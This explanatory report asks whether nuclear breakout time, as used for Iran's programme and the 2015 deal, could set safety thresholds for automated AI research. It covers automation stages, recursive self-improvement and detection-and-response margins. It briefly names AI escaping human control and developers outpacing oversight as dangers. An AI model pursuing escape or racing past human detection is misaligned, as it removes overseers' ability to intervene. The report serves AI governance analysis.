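# Breakout time for automated AI research: can an estimate of time remaining set safety thresholds?

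## What is breakout time, and what would it mean for AI research?

In nuclear nonproliferation, breakout time is the estimated time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon, once it decided to. The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran designed its limits to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. The term has since been used in arguments about artificial intelligence, where it means the time a developer would need to get from a permitted level of capability to a dangerous one. AI systems now do much of the everyday work of building new AI systems, and a developer that handed over more of that work might make this move quickly.

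### The nuclear measure

The amount of material that counts as "enough for one weapon" is a convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, calls it a significant quantity. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the agency's definition: an approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". Moore's point is that this is not the least material that could make a bomb, though people often think it is. The figure allows for losses in processing, and the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about who might be building the weapon, uses a figure for plutonium half as large. Inspectors have to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits, so halving it would mean roughly twice as many inspections. The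 IAEA is short of money, and any change to the figure becomes a political matter.

The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, explains that they measure only the time until a state has the material for a bomb. The state would still have to design and build an explosive device, fit it to a missile and, usually, test it, which the association estimates would take several months or longer. The association also doubts that Iran would break out for a single untested bomb, and several bombs would take more material and so more time. Timing the material is still useful because making it is arguably the hardest and most expensive step, and the later work is easier to hide.

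Breakout in the strict sense happens at facilities the state has declared to inspectors. Reaching the same goal through secret facilities is called sneak-out. According to the Arms Control Association, US intelligence agencies have judged sneak-out the more likely path for Iran if it chose to build a weapon. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, called it the hardest violation to detect. A breakout estimate for the declared plants gives no information about sneak-out.

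As the Iran talks neared their end, Heinonen proposed treating the allowed breakout time as the time needed to detect a violation plus the time needed to act on it. If Iran did not try to hide the violation, he expected inspectors to notice within about two weeks and their governing board to need another week or two. If Iran did try to hide it, laboratory work and follow-up could take three months, leaving governments only three or four months to act. The important quantity in practice is therefore the warning margin, which is the breakout time minus the time needed to detect the attempt and respond. If detection is slow, even a long breakout time can leave no margin.

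### From coding help to research without people

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing AI research and development. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop, sorts that work by the two jobs that drive it at most leading companies. Research engineers write and debug the code for experiments, keep it from crashing and assemble datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, decide which experiments deserve computing power and interpret unexpected results. AI has so far been most useful for the engineers' tasks. The more of the scientists' tasks it takes on, the more advanced the automation.

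In partial automation, AI systems do much of the coding and experimental work, while people choose and judge the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a typical case. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's AI model, a little text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting after another, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This work would normally have taken two or three days. The engineer still chose which problem to solve. This stage also includes the "research intern" in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

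In substantial automation, AI systems do most of the research work, including much of the choosing and judging. For example, a lab might want to know why its new model stops before finishing long tasks. The AI systems list possible causes, decide which are worth a week of computing time, drop those that don't explain the problem, and propose a change to the training method. A person reads the result and approves or rejects it. Anthropic tried something like this on a small scale in April 2026. People picked the problem (whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one) and wrote the scoring rule, and AI agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap that defined the problem, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week, though the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. OpenAI wants an "automated AI researcher" by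 March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

In full automation, AI systems carry out the whole research cycle without needing people. They decide that the next model needs different training data, collect it, approve the expensive training run, test the new model and replace themselves with it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the process of reaching this point "handoff". It divides handoff into execution, review and decision-making, and finds decision-making the least advanced. It counts handoff as complete only when AI agents have both the ability and the authority to do all this. For a breakout estimate, the ability probably matters more, because a company whose systems could run the whole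 cycle, but which still requires human approval, can drop that requirement in an afternoon.

Published definitions don't match these stages or each other. Anthropic describes a possible future in which AI development is "substantially automated" but people still set directions and judge results. Under the definitions above, that is a late form of partial automation. Pistillo and colleagues use a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "AI leads" level, agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. A company could reach that level on most of its tasks while people still chose every task.

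*ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open AI model for mathematics and search, uses a five-level ladder on which "partial automation" covers only workflows that people have specified in advance. Its ratings differ by two full levels from one research task to another, so the report favors describing autonomy task by task. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and drew three stages from their answers: research speedup, collaboration and full loop automation. People keep the high-level direction in the collaboration stage, so it also counts as partial automation. An estimate of the "time to substantial automation" is therefore of little use unless readers know which definition it follows.

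### Self-improvement and speed

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human work. Full automation of AI research would make this possible. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its *Technical primer* that people often use the term for full automation itself. Distinguishing the two is useful because AI systems that improve without human work do not necessarily improve quickly.

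A software intelligence explosion is a large, rapid acceleration of AI progress driven only by software advances that AI makes, without more or better chips. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that running many copies of AI researchers in parallel could add the equivalent of millions more. The argument is that these copies would improve AI software, the improved software would make them better researchers, and the cycle would repeat.

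In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) weigh this feedback against diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more effort. If the feedback is stronger, progress keeps speeding up, and GovAI describes a scenario in which years of progress happen in months or less. If diminishing returns are stronger, progress speeds up at first, but the acceleration then fades. Bottlenecks could also hold progress back, because research goes no faster than its slowest necessary step. Anthropic has already found human code review becoming a bottleneck as AI writes more of the code. Toner and colleagues report that the workshop participants with strong views on this mostly fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to a high degree of automation and the other expecting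 a much earlier plateau.

The acceleration factor measures a speed-up by dividing the current pace of AI progress by its pace in a stated earlier period. At a factor of two, what used to be a year's progress takes six months. Safety testing does not automatically keep up. If an evaluation takes two months to design and run, its results describe a model that is two months old, and faster research widens the gap between that model and the newest one. AISI warns that speed-ups could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. Toner and colleagues likewise argue that executives, policymakers and the public would have less time to notice a problem, understand it and intervene.

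Some safety work might also get faster. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open empirical question whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Public institutions are harder to speed up. Anthropic concedes, for example, that more intelligence can't make an election happen sooner than the constitution allows.

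### Three intervals

The time between today's AI research and a serious danger has three parts: from partial to substantial automation, from substantial to full automation, and from full automation to dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone cause mass casualties or to escape human control. Writers often fail to distinguish them. For example, Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier companies expect handoff to be complete, with no person in the loop, between 2027 and 2028. One of their two sources is OpenAI's post on research acceleration, but OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that can work "under human supervision", which is closer to substantial automation than to full.

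*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, has a similar problem. It first defines danger as systems that could take control from humans or enable mass-casualty attacks, but later counts full RSI itself as a dangerous level. An estimate that ends at full RSI leaves out any time between full automation and a catastrophic capability.

The three waits could differ greatly in length. Pistillo and colleagues argue that once AI does most of the work, the remaining human steps delay everything else, so each further handover brings a bigger speed-up than the one before. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If Pistillo and colleagues are right, the wait between substantial and full automation could be short. Some dangers may arrive before full automation, leaving no wait after it. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary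 evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's safety policy. People were still setting OpenAI's research priorities at the time.

This report focuses mainly on the interval from partial to substantial automation. It ends while people still help decide what research gets done, so it is the more promising place to look for a warning. Like nuclear breakout time, it also ends before the harm itself. A state with enough material for a bomb does not yet have one, and a company with substantially automated research need not have built anything dangerous.

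### A limit set by time

AI developers already publish policies, called frontier safety frameworks, on which capabilities call for which safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability or effect at which such a framework, or a law, requires stronger measures. For example, OpenAI required Astra to run in higher-security research environments because of preliminary evidence about its cyber capabilities. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, and most of the freed capacity went to other models.

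Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for automated research itself. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches this threshold when it sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research (an acceleration factor of two), and automation is a plausible cause.

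These thresholds depend on what a system can do or how fast research is moving. A time-based threshold would instead depend on how long a determined developer would need to reach a specified dangerous level. Its designers would estimate that time from various starting points and permit only those that leave enough time to detect the attempt and stop it. *AI breakout time* argues that a model 80% of the way to the dangerous level may be harmless in itself, yet a rogue developer might cover the rest before anyone noticed. The limit is therefore set below that level. It would have to be lowered if more chips, or a leaked method for training models more cheaply, shortened the time remaining, even if the permitted model stayed the same.

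Evaluators can test whether a model succeeds at a hacking task, but they can't test it for time remaining, because estimating the time left before a danger means forecasting a whole research process. Toner and colleagues found that experts disagree about how that process works, so much that new data on automation may not settle who is right. Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues disagreed even about whether regulatory "red lines", a simpler kind of limit, were a good idea at all. The central question is whether a safety threshold can be based on the time left before a danger instead of the danger itself, given how uncertain any estimate of that time is likely to be.

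## How do analysts estimate nuclear breakout time, and why do they disagree?

Analysts start a breakout estimate with what inspectors can count. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service, lists the main factors as how much uranium a state has, how far that uranium is already enriched, and how fast the state's plants could enrich it further. Enriching uranium means raising its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors need a small share and weapons a very large one. Misztal and Ruhe (2022), in *Iran’s Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, split the last factor into the number of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and the efficiency of each one. The stock can matter more than the machines, because a state that already holds material close to weapons grade needs little further enrichment.

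A breakout estimate depends on how well the centrifuges work as well as how many there are. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), the performance of Iran's oldest model was fairly well known from more than ten years of inspectors' reports, and the United States reportedly kept a set of the same machines to check its assumptions. Iran's newer models had no such public record, so estimates that included them were rougher.

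For the rest of the estimate, analysts have to judge how quickly Iran could adapt its plants, how many machines would break in the rush, how fast it could install more and how much material it would waste. Iran had never made weapons-grade uranium, so they had no earlier attempt to go by. *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that Iran's own leaders couldn't be confident of their breakout time either.

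### Published estimates for Iran

Many people who publish breakout estimates also take a side on the 2015 deal. The Arms Control Association supported it, and in 2020 urged the United States and Iran to return to full compliance. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), where Misztal and Ruhe worked, opposed it. The position of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, is less clear. IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* describes a 2013 study in which the institute urged negotiators to lengthen Iran's breakout time, as the deal later did. But the institute's founder, the former UN inspector David Albright, often publishes with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a prominent opponent of the deal. FDD's *David Albright* page lists their joint assessments.

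The table gives the main estimates from before the strikes of June 2025. Each is the time needed to make enough material for one bomb, not to build the bomb itself, a distinction that headlines often omit. Despite its title, *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (Bernard, 2023) reports an estimate of the time to make the fuel.

| Date | Estimate | Who made it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
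| 2013 | 1.0 to 1.6 months | Institute for Science and International Security, in IBTimes UK | Iran can use all of its most enriched stock |
| Shortly before the 2015 deal | 2 to 3 months | Official estimate, in *Uranium* | Iran uses every installed machine and its low-enriched stock |
| First ten years of the deal | About 12 months | Obama administration, in *Uranium* | Machines work as well as inspectors have observed, and no better |
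| Mid-2020 | 3 to 6 months | Range given by the Arms Control Association | Performance of the newer machines is uncertain |
| February 2022 | 4.8 to 6.5 months under a revived deal | Misztal and Ruhe | Iran reinstalls the advanced machines that the deal would let it store |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | State Department official, in the Congressional Research Service briefing | Iran's program as it stood, well past the deal's limits |
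| September 2023 | 12 days | Institute for Science and International Security, in Bernard | Stocks as the IAEA had just reported them |
| May 2025 | "Probably less than one week" | US Defense Intelligence Agency, in the Congressional Research Service briefing | Iran's program as it stood before the strikes |

The text of the deal does not mention the one-year figure. A State Department official later called the figure helpful in "selling" the deal politically, according to an earlier edition of the same briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024). But the Arms Control Association notes that Dan Coats, President Trump's director of national intelligence, gave a similar assessment in January 2019. Trump had already left the deal by then and had reason to want a shorter estimate.

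Misztal and Ruhe wrote their paper to argue against reviving the deal on its old terms. They based their higher figure on the machines Iran was running in February 2022 and their lower one on the larger fleet it planned to have. They also defined breakout by a slightly smaller amount of material than the IAEA's significant quantity. Still, State Department officials in the Biden administration also expected a revived deal to leave Iran less than a year from a bomb's worth of material, because Iran had learned a lot from running better machines. Iran would have kept that knowledge even if a new deal had removed the machines, as Misztal and Ruhe wanted.

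The estimates agree most closely when breakout time is shortest. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress that Iran needed 10 to 15 days, and six months later the institute estimated 12 days. By then Iran was producing uranium close to weapons grade, so little work remained on which analysts' assumptions could differ. For late 2013, when more work remained, the Arms Control Association gives two to three months and a table in *Uranium* gives one to two.

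### After the strikes of June 2025

After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, official estimates of the setback varied widely. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported an early finding by the Defense Intelligence Agency that the strikes had set Iran back only a few months. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* collects several other estimates. The Pentagon estimated one to two years. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said Iran would need "years" to rebuild the sites, and Israel's atomic energy commission said the strikes had set Iran back "many years". *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes much of the confusion to people answering different questions, such as how long Iran would take to rebuild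 its whole program and how long it would take to get one weapon.

US intelligence agencies also estimate how long Iran would need to make a finished bomb. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports that before the strikes they estimated three to six months, and afterwards nine months to a year. They had not changed the later estimate two months into a second war, which began in February 2026. These estimates are much longer than the breakout times in the table mainly because they include building the bomb.

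CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* estimated breakout time for two scenarios but called any estimate "highly speculative". Iran would need roughly one to three months if it could still reach its whole stock of enriched uranium, and at least six to twelve months if the strikes had destroyed or buried the more enriched part. Both scenarios assume that Iran had thousands of centrifuges stored outside the bombed plants.

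More than a year later, the IAEA still can't say which scenario is closer to the truth. Its inspectors should check material this close to weapons grade every month, but they have been unable to verify Iran's stock since the strikes, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). As a result, the count of material, which used to be the firmest part of a breakout estimate, is now one of the weakest. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know the exact location of one enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the bombing began. The Institute for Science and International Security has estimated how much of the stock is buried at each site, but Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026)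 notes that nobody has independently confirmed part of that estimate. The Congressional Research Service calls the status of Iran's program unclear, and the most recent official breakout figure in its October 2026 briefing dates from May 2025.

The wars may have slowed Iran in ways that breakout time doesn't capture. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes the institute's finding that strikes had wrecked important facilities and killed people central to the weapons effort. Albright argues that bombs can destroy practical know-how, though not knowledge. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations thinks "the capability is largely still there". Both could be right, since a state can keep its uranium but lose some of the people who would have turned it into a weapon.

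### Why the same data give different answers

The Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran’s nuclear breakout time* (2015), an article that favors engagement with Iran, says breakout time is "estimated rather than calculated". Even the governments negotiating with Iran reached different estimates from the same numbers, because they disagreed about how efficient the average centrifuge was and how long Iran would need to prepare its material and adapt its plants. Most estimates also left out the kind of technical problems that had plagued Iran's program for a decade.

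In 2015, for example, analysts disputed the one-year figure. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, thought it "laughable" to assume that Iran would rush for a bomb using only the centrifuges the deal let it run, when it would have about 14,000 more in storage. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* replied to him. Its author supported the deal and had helped write the US government's fact sheet on an interim agreement in 2013. He agreed that Iran would use the spares but doubted that it could do so quickly. During its fastest expansion, Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in one year and 6,000 in the next, and centrifuges tend to break when engineers hurry.

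Kuperman also argued that Iran could make a bomb with less than a significant quantity. Brookings replied that a state taking such a risk for its first bomb would want to be certain the bomb would work. Olli Heinonen, the former IAEA safeguards chief, and his co-author Henderson argued that the official assumption about the efficiency of Iran's machines might be wrong, because their efficiency had varied over the years. The reply was that Iran had wanted a large stock of uranium and had little reason to hide what its machines could do, so their average performance was a fair guide.

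Both sides had the same inspection reports but disagreed about what Iranian engineers could do quickly and what Iran's leaders would risk. Better measurements of the declared plants would have resolved little of that disagreement. Seven years later, Misztal and Ruhe returned to the question of stored centrifuges and were more pessimistic, because the centrifuges would now be more advanced and Iran would need to reinstall fewer of them to get the same capacity.

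Analysts sometimes disagree because they are timing different things. Before the strikes, according to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, US intelligence thought Iran needed one to two weeks to make the material and at least three more months to assemble a deliverable weapon. Israel's Mossad thought Iran could have a bomb in 15 days. The US estimate was for a deliverable weapon and the Israeli estimate was for a crude device, so they conflict much less than they seem to.

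### One bomb's worth of material

Even a perfect estimate of the time Iran needs to produce material for one bomb might measure the wrong thing, because Iran might not break out for a single bomb. The Crisis Group argues that Iran would want enough material for at least two so that it could test one, which doubles the estimate, and that a small arsenal would take several times as long. The Brookings reply calls having a single crude weapon the most precarious position a state can be in, because it invites an attack and leaves nothing to retaliate with. The Arms Control Association also doubts that Iran would break out for one bomb, and adds that producing more material would give other countries more chances to detect and block the attempt.

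The association's other main criticism is that breakout time measures capacity, not intent. Iran's record supports this. The Crisis Group pointed out in 2015 that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years, yet Iran had not rushed to build a bomb. From 2022 it was down to a week or two, and in 2025 US intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. By July 2026 capacity and intent may even have moved in opposite directions, and a breakout estimate would reflect only the change in capacity. Bombing had wrecked the known enrichment plants, but Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) describes a US assessment that the new supreme leader wants nuclear weapons far more than his father did. Much of the intelligence on his views dates from before the war.

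Opponents of the deal also criticize the measure. JINSA's *Iran Baseline Report* (2026) objects to a focus on declared uranium that it traces to the 2015 deal. It also says the deal never gave a full picture of Iran's secret weapons work. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar but milder criticism, calling the one-year estimate incomplete because it left out sneak-out.

An obvious reply to the one-bomb objection is that a warning measure should be pessimistic. If the estimate is too long, governments may act after Iran already has the material, whereas an estimate that is too short only makes them prepare for a rush that never comes. According to the 2024 briefing, the former State Department official Robert Einhorn described the Obama administration's aim in much this way, as denying Iran the means to break out faster than other countries could intervene. For that purpose, it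 hardly matters whether Iran's leaders would be satisfied with one bomb.

The institute's 2013 study gives what is probably a better reason for estimating the time to produce enough material for a single bomb. Once Iran had the material, it would most likely do the remaining work at secret sites, and outsiders might not detect that work until Iran tested a device. In that case, governments couldn't count on seeing anything during the extra months Iran would need for a second or third bomb. The Arms Control Association thinks there would still be some time to intervene.

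An estimate can always be made more pessimistic, though. The one-year figure assumed that Iran's machines would perform as officials had observed, several times below their theoretical capacity, so it was not a true worst case. According to *Uranium*, some outside experts thought that Iran could cut the year by a few months or more if it improved the machines, rearranged them and brought others out of storage. The institute's 2013 figure assumed that nearly everything went well for Iran. How pessimistic an estimate should be depends on how much time governments need, and people disagree about that too. The Crisis Group argued that the United States could launch air strikes within days of an alarm, so there was little practical difference between six, 12 and 24 months. Misztal and Ruhe thought that detection and response might become difficult below two months. If both views are roughly right,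 it mattered less than either side claimed whether the deal gave a full 12 months. But if detecting a hidden violation takes three months, as Heinonen expected, a breakout time of six months is already tight.

A worst-case estimate can also do harm. The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that focusing on breakout gives the impression that other countries must stop a state before it has one bomb's worth of material, which could be used to justify military strikes. It expected strikes only to delay Iran's program, and thought they might push Iran to seek a weapon as a deterrent. One way to limit this risk is to give breakout time less weight, as the Institute for Science and International Security does in its own ratings. In its *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter*, a short breakout time is one of six components of the threat score, along with others such as hostile actions and a lack of transparency.

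## How was verification built around a one-year target, and did it work?

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited uranium and centrifuges to slow a breakout and set up inspections to reveal one sooner. The warning margin had to leave other governments time to agree that Iran was cheating, choose a response and carry it out. Negotiators could settle the limits and inspections with Iran, but response time depended mostly on their own governments.

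### Detection, response and the choice of one year

The IAEA publishes targets, called timeliness goals, for how quickly its inspections should detect that a state has diverted nuclear material. The goal is one month for material that could go into a bomb without further enrichment, such as highly enriched uranium. It is three months if that material is still irradiated, like the plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and one year for material that needs more processing first, including low-enriched uranium. The goals are shorter where less work remains to make a bomb. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, fresh material takes less time and effort to turn into bomb parts than irradiated material.

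Almost all the uranium that the deal let Iran keep was low-enriched, for which the ordinary detection goal was one year. That was too slow for a one-year breakout time, because Iran might have finished its breakout before the alarm came. The deal needed much faster detection. Heinonen's estimate was a few weeks for an open violation and about three months for a hidden one.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* estimated that the shortest breakout time governments could cope with was about a month, because the deal had a 30-day process for settling disputes. With less time, the parties would struggle to stop Iran. This estimate is low, since it allows for little beyond the formal procedure.

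In early 2015, the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a think tank that opposed the emerging deal, collected some of the reasons US officials and outside experts had given for a one-year target. Secretary of State John Kerry promised to lengthen breakout time from about two months to at least a year, which would give the world more "time to act". David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security argued that a short breakout time would leave military intervention as the only possible response. Gary Samore, who had coordinated arms control policy in President Obama's first term, said the administration needed the figure to win support for the deal from Congress and US allies.

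These reasons favor a year over two months, but they don't explain why the target was a year rather than nine months or 18. The Bipartisan Policy Center notes that the 2013 interim deal aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at only two to three months. The one-year figure was probably a judgment about what seemed safe and what Congress would accept, rather than a sum of separate estimates of how long detection and response would take.

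### Limits, inspections and expiry dates

The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, publishes the annex that sets out Iran's nuclear commitments. The table combines the annex's main terms with summaries from the Arms Control Association, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Natanz was Iran's main enrichment site, and Fordow was a smaller plant deep underground.

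| Commitment | Duration | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest model | 10 years | Lengthen breakout time |
| A stock of at most 300 kg of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67% | 15 years | Lengthen breakout time |
| Enrichment only at Natanz, and no nuclear material at Fordow | 15 years | Lengthen breakout time and simplify inspection |
| Access to Natanz for inspectors, daily if they ask | 15 years | Shorten detection |
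| Continuous monitoring of stored centrifuges | 15 years | Shorten detection |
| Monitoring of important centrifuge parts and the equipment that makes them | 20 years | Guard against sneak-out |
| Monitoring of all uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | Guard against sneak-out |
| Wider inspection rights under an agreement called the Additional Protocol | Permanent | Guard against sneak-out |

The limits on enrichment end before the supply-chain monitoring does. From the eleventh year, Iran could start to expand its enrichment and so shorten its breakout time, but inspectors would still be tracking its ore and centrifuge parts.

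That tracking was the deal's main protection against sneak-out. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, so inspectors followed both from the start of the supply chain. They could check that all ore concentrate, mined or imported, reached a declared conversion plant. Iran also had to declare every place that made two centrifuge parts, rotor tubes and bellows, and give inspectors an inventory of the parts, which they could count and number. To supply a secret plant, Iran would have had to take material from the monitored chain or build a second one undetected. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also lists rules on how Iran could buy nuclear material and equipment from abroad.

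If the IAEA suspected secret work at an undeclared site, it would first ask Iran to explain. The annex sets no deadline for this step. If the explanation didn't satisfy the agency, it could request access, and the two sides then had 14 days to agree on how to resolve the matter. After that, a commission of the deal's members had up to seven days to advise on what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it. Five of the commission's eight members could decide by vote, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could together decide without the other three.

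These 24 days are a small part of a year, but they would use up most of a one-month breakout time, and the 30-day dispute process would use up all of it. The deal's procedures could be this slow only because its limits kept Iran so far from having enough material for a bomb.

### Was the target useful?

Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* argues for the one-year target by comparing it with Iran's breakout time before the deal, which was two to three months. Breakout using plutonium, the other route to a bomb, would take far longer than a year under the deal. The article accepts that people could reasonably doubt whether breakout was a realistic enough risk to base a policy on.

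One of the seven objections the FPRI published during the talks was that extra time might not help. It said the United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb Iran's plants, and Iran's leaders were unlikely to back down after starting a rush for the bomb. A short breakout time might even deter them better, because they would expect an immediate attack. Albright's argument is a good reply. He says that governments with only weeks to act can't try anything except force, and that a negotiated solution is more reliable than bombing. Nobody knows whether a year would have been enough to negotiate one, since inspectors never caught Iran rushing for a bomb.

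The FPRI also shared the Crisis Group's objection that Iran would want more than one bomb's worth of material. The usual reply is that a warning should come early.

The remaining five objections were about whether the limits would really keep Iran a year away:

- **Stored centrifuges.** Iran would disconnect its spare machines but not destroy them. North Korea had reversed similar measures faster than expected, and Albright's institute could find no way of disabling Iran's machines that would take more than six months to undo. The final deal put the spares under continuous monitoring, so inspectors would at least know when Iran started to reinstall them.
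- **Unknown centrifuges.** Heinonen had said that Iran might have thousands of advanced machines, or the parts for them, outside its declared plants. The inventory of rotor tubes and bellows was a partial answer. It still began with Iran's own declaration.
- **The limit on uranium stocks.** This works only while Iran keeps selling or diluting the excess, and the FPRI warned that it could simply stop. Brookings had more confidence in the limit, because most of the work of reaching weapons grade comes in the early stages of enrichment. A state with little enriched uranium has to do that work first.
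- **A limit on total output.** Negotiators had discussed capping how much enrichment Iran's centrifuges did, which the FPRI thought Iran could quickly reverse. The final deal capped the number and type of machines.
- **Fordow.** The FPRI expected any serious breakout to happen there, because the plant might survive even American air strikes. The deal banned enrichment at Fordow for 15 years, and Iran Watch records that about 2,000 of its centrifuges went into monitored storage. But Iran kept the plant, with 1,044 machines still in place.

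The expiry dates were harder to defend. Obama said that by years 13 to 15 Iran's breakout time "would have shrunk almost down to zero". The Bipartisan Policy Center was slightly less pessimistic, calculating about ten weeks from year 13 and less than three weeks by the end of year 16 if Iran built advanced centrifuges as fast as the deal allowed. Supporters replied that inspections would continue, some indefinitely. The center answered that inspections no longer help once Iran can produce the material faster than anyone can detect it.

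Brookings agreed that the breakout time for uranium would probably shorten after 2030, and said the ten-year limits would end in 2025. By that count, the guaranteed one-year breakout time would already have expired even if every party had kept to the deal. A breakout target with an expiry date only postpones the problem unless governments use the time to negotiate a successor agreement, though supporters can still argue that a ten-year delay was worth having.

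### The deal after 2018

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran was still keeping to the limits in January 2019, but that May it began to break them in steps, telling the IAEA about each one in advance. According to the Arms Control Association, Iranian officials said they would return to compliance if the other parties delivered the promised sanctions relief. Official breakout estimates fell from about a year to as little as a week by March 2022.

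Detection worked well in this period, since inspectors could watch and report the breaches as they happened, but the response failed. Governments had planned for a sudden rush, which might have united them against Iran. Instead, Iran moved slowly and openly, and could point out that the United States had left the deal first. The Western members also lost their fifth vote on the deal's commission when the United States withdrew.

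The FPRI partly foresaw this in 2015. It warned that Iran might try to win concessions by no longer giving up its enriched uranium while keeping to the rest of the deal, because Iran's leaders would calculate that nobody would start a war over inaction.

The withdrawal, Iran's breaches and the failure to negotiate a way back were political failures that a better breakout estimate would not have prevented. The estimates that officials and analysts published did show Iran getting closer. But the one-year target was also weak because governments had no agreed plan for what to do when the estimate fell to nine months or to three. The deal's formal procedures responded only to violations, so a fall in the estimate could not trigger them by itself.

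The target also depended on how good Iran's engineers were, and they got better. The deal allowed some research on advanced centrifuges, so Iran would have learned something even if everyone had complied, but it learned much more after 2019.

The IAEA then lost most of its supply-chain monitoring. *Coming Up Short*, a 2026 essay on what a new deal could achieve, notes that monitoring of centrifuge manufacturing largely ended in 2021. After that, a breakout estimate for the declared plants could still be fairly good, but confidence that Iran had no secret stock of centrifuges was bound to fall.

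Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but not in response to a detected breakout. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, including Fordow. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites, in violation of its safeguards agreement. The strikes probably lengthened breakout time by destroying centrifuges, but they also led to much slower detection, so nobody outside Iran can say with confidence whether the warning margin grew or shrank.

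### The position in late 2026

Inspections partly recovered for a while. In November 2025 the head of the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the sites the strikes had not damaged. A second war began in February 2026, and a year after his November statement he reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

Inspectors still can't verify the stockpile of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% that Iran had before the 2025 strikes. In its November 13 report, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

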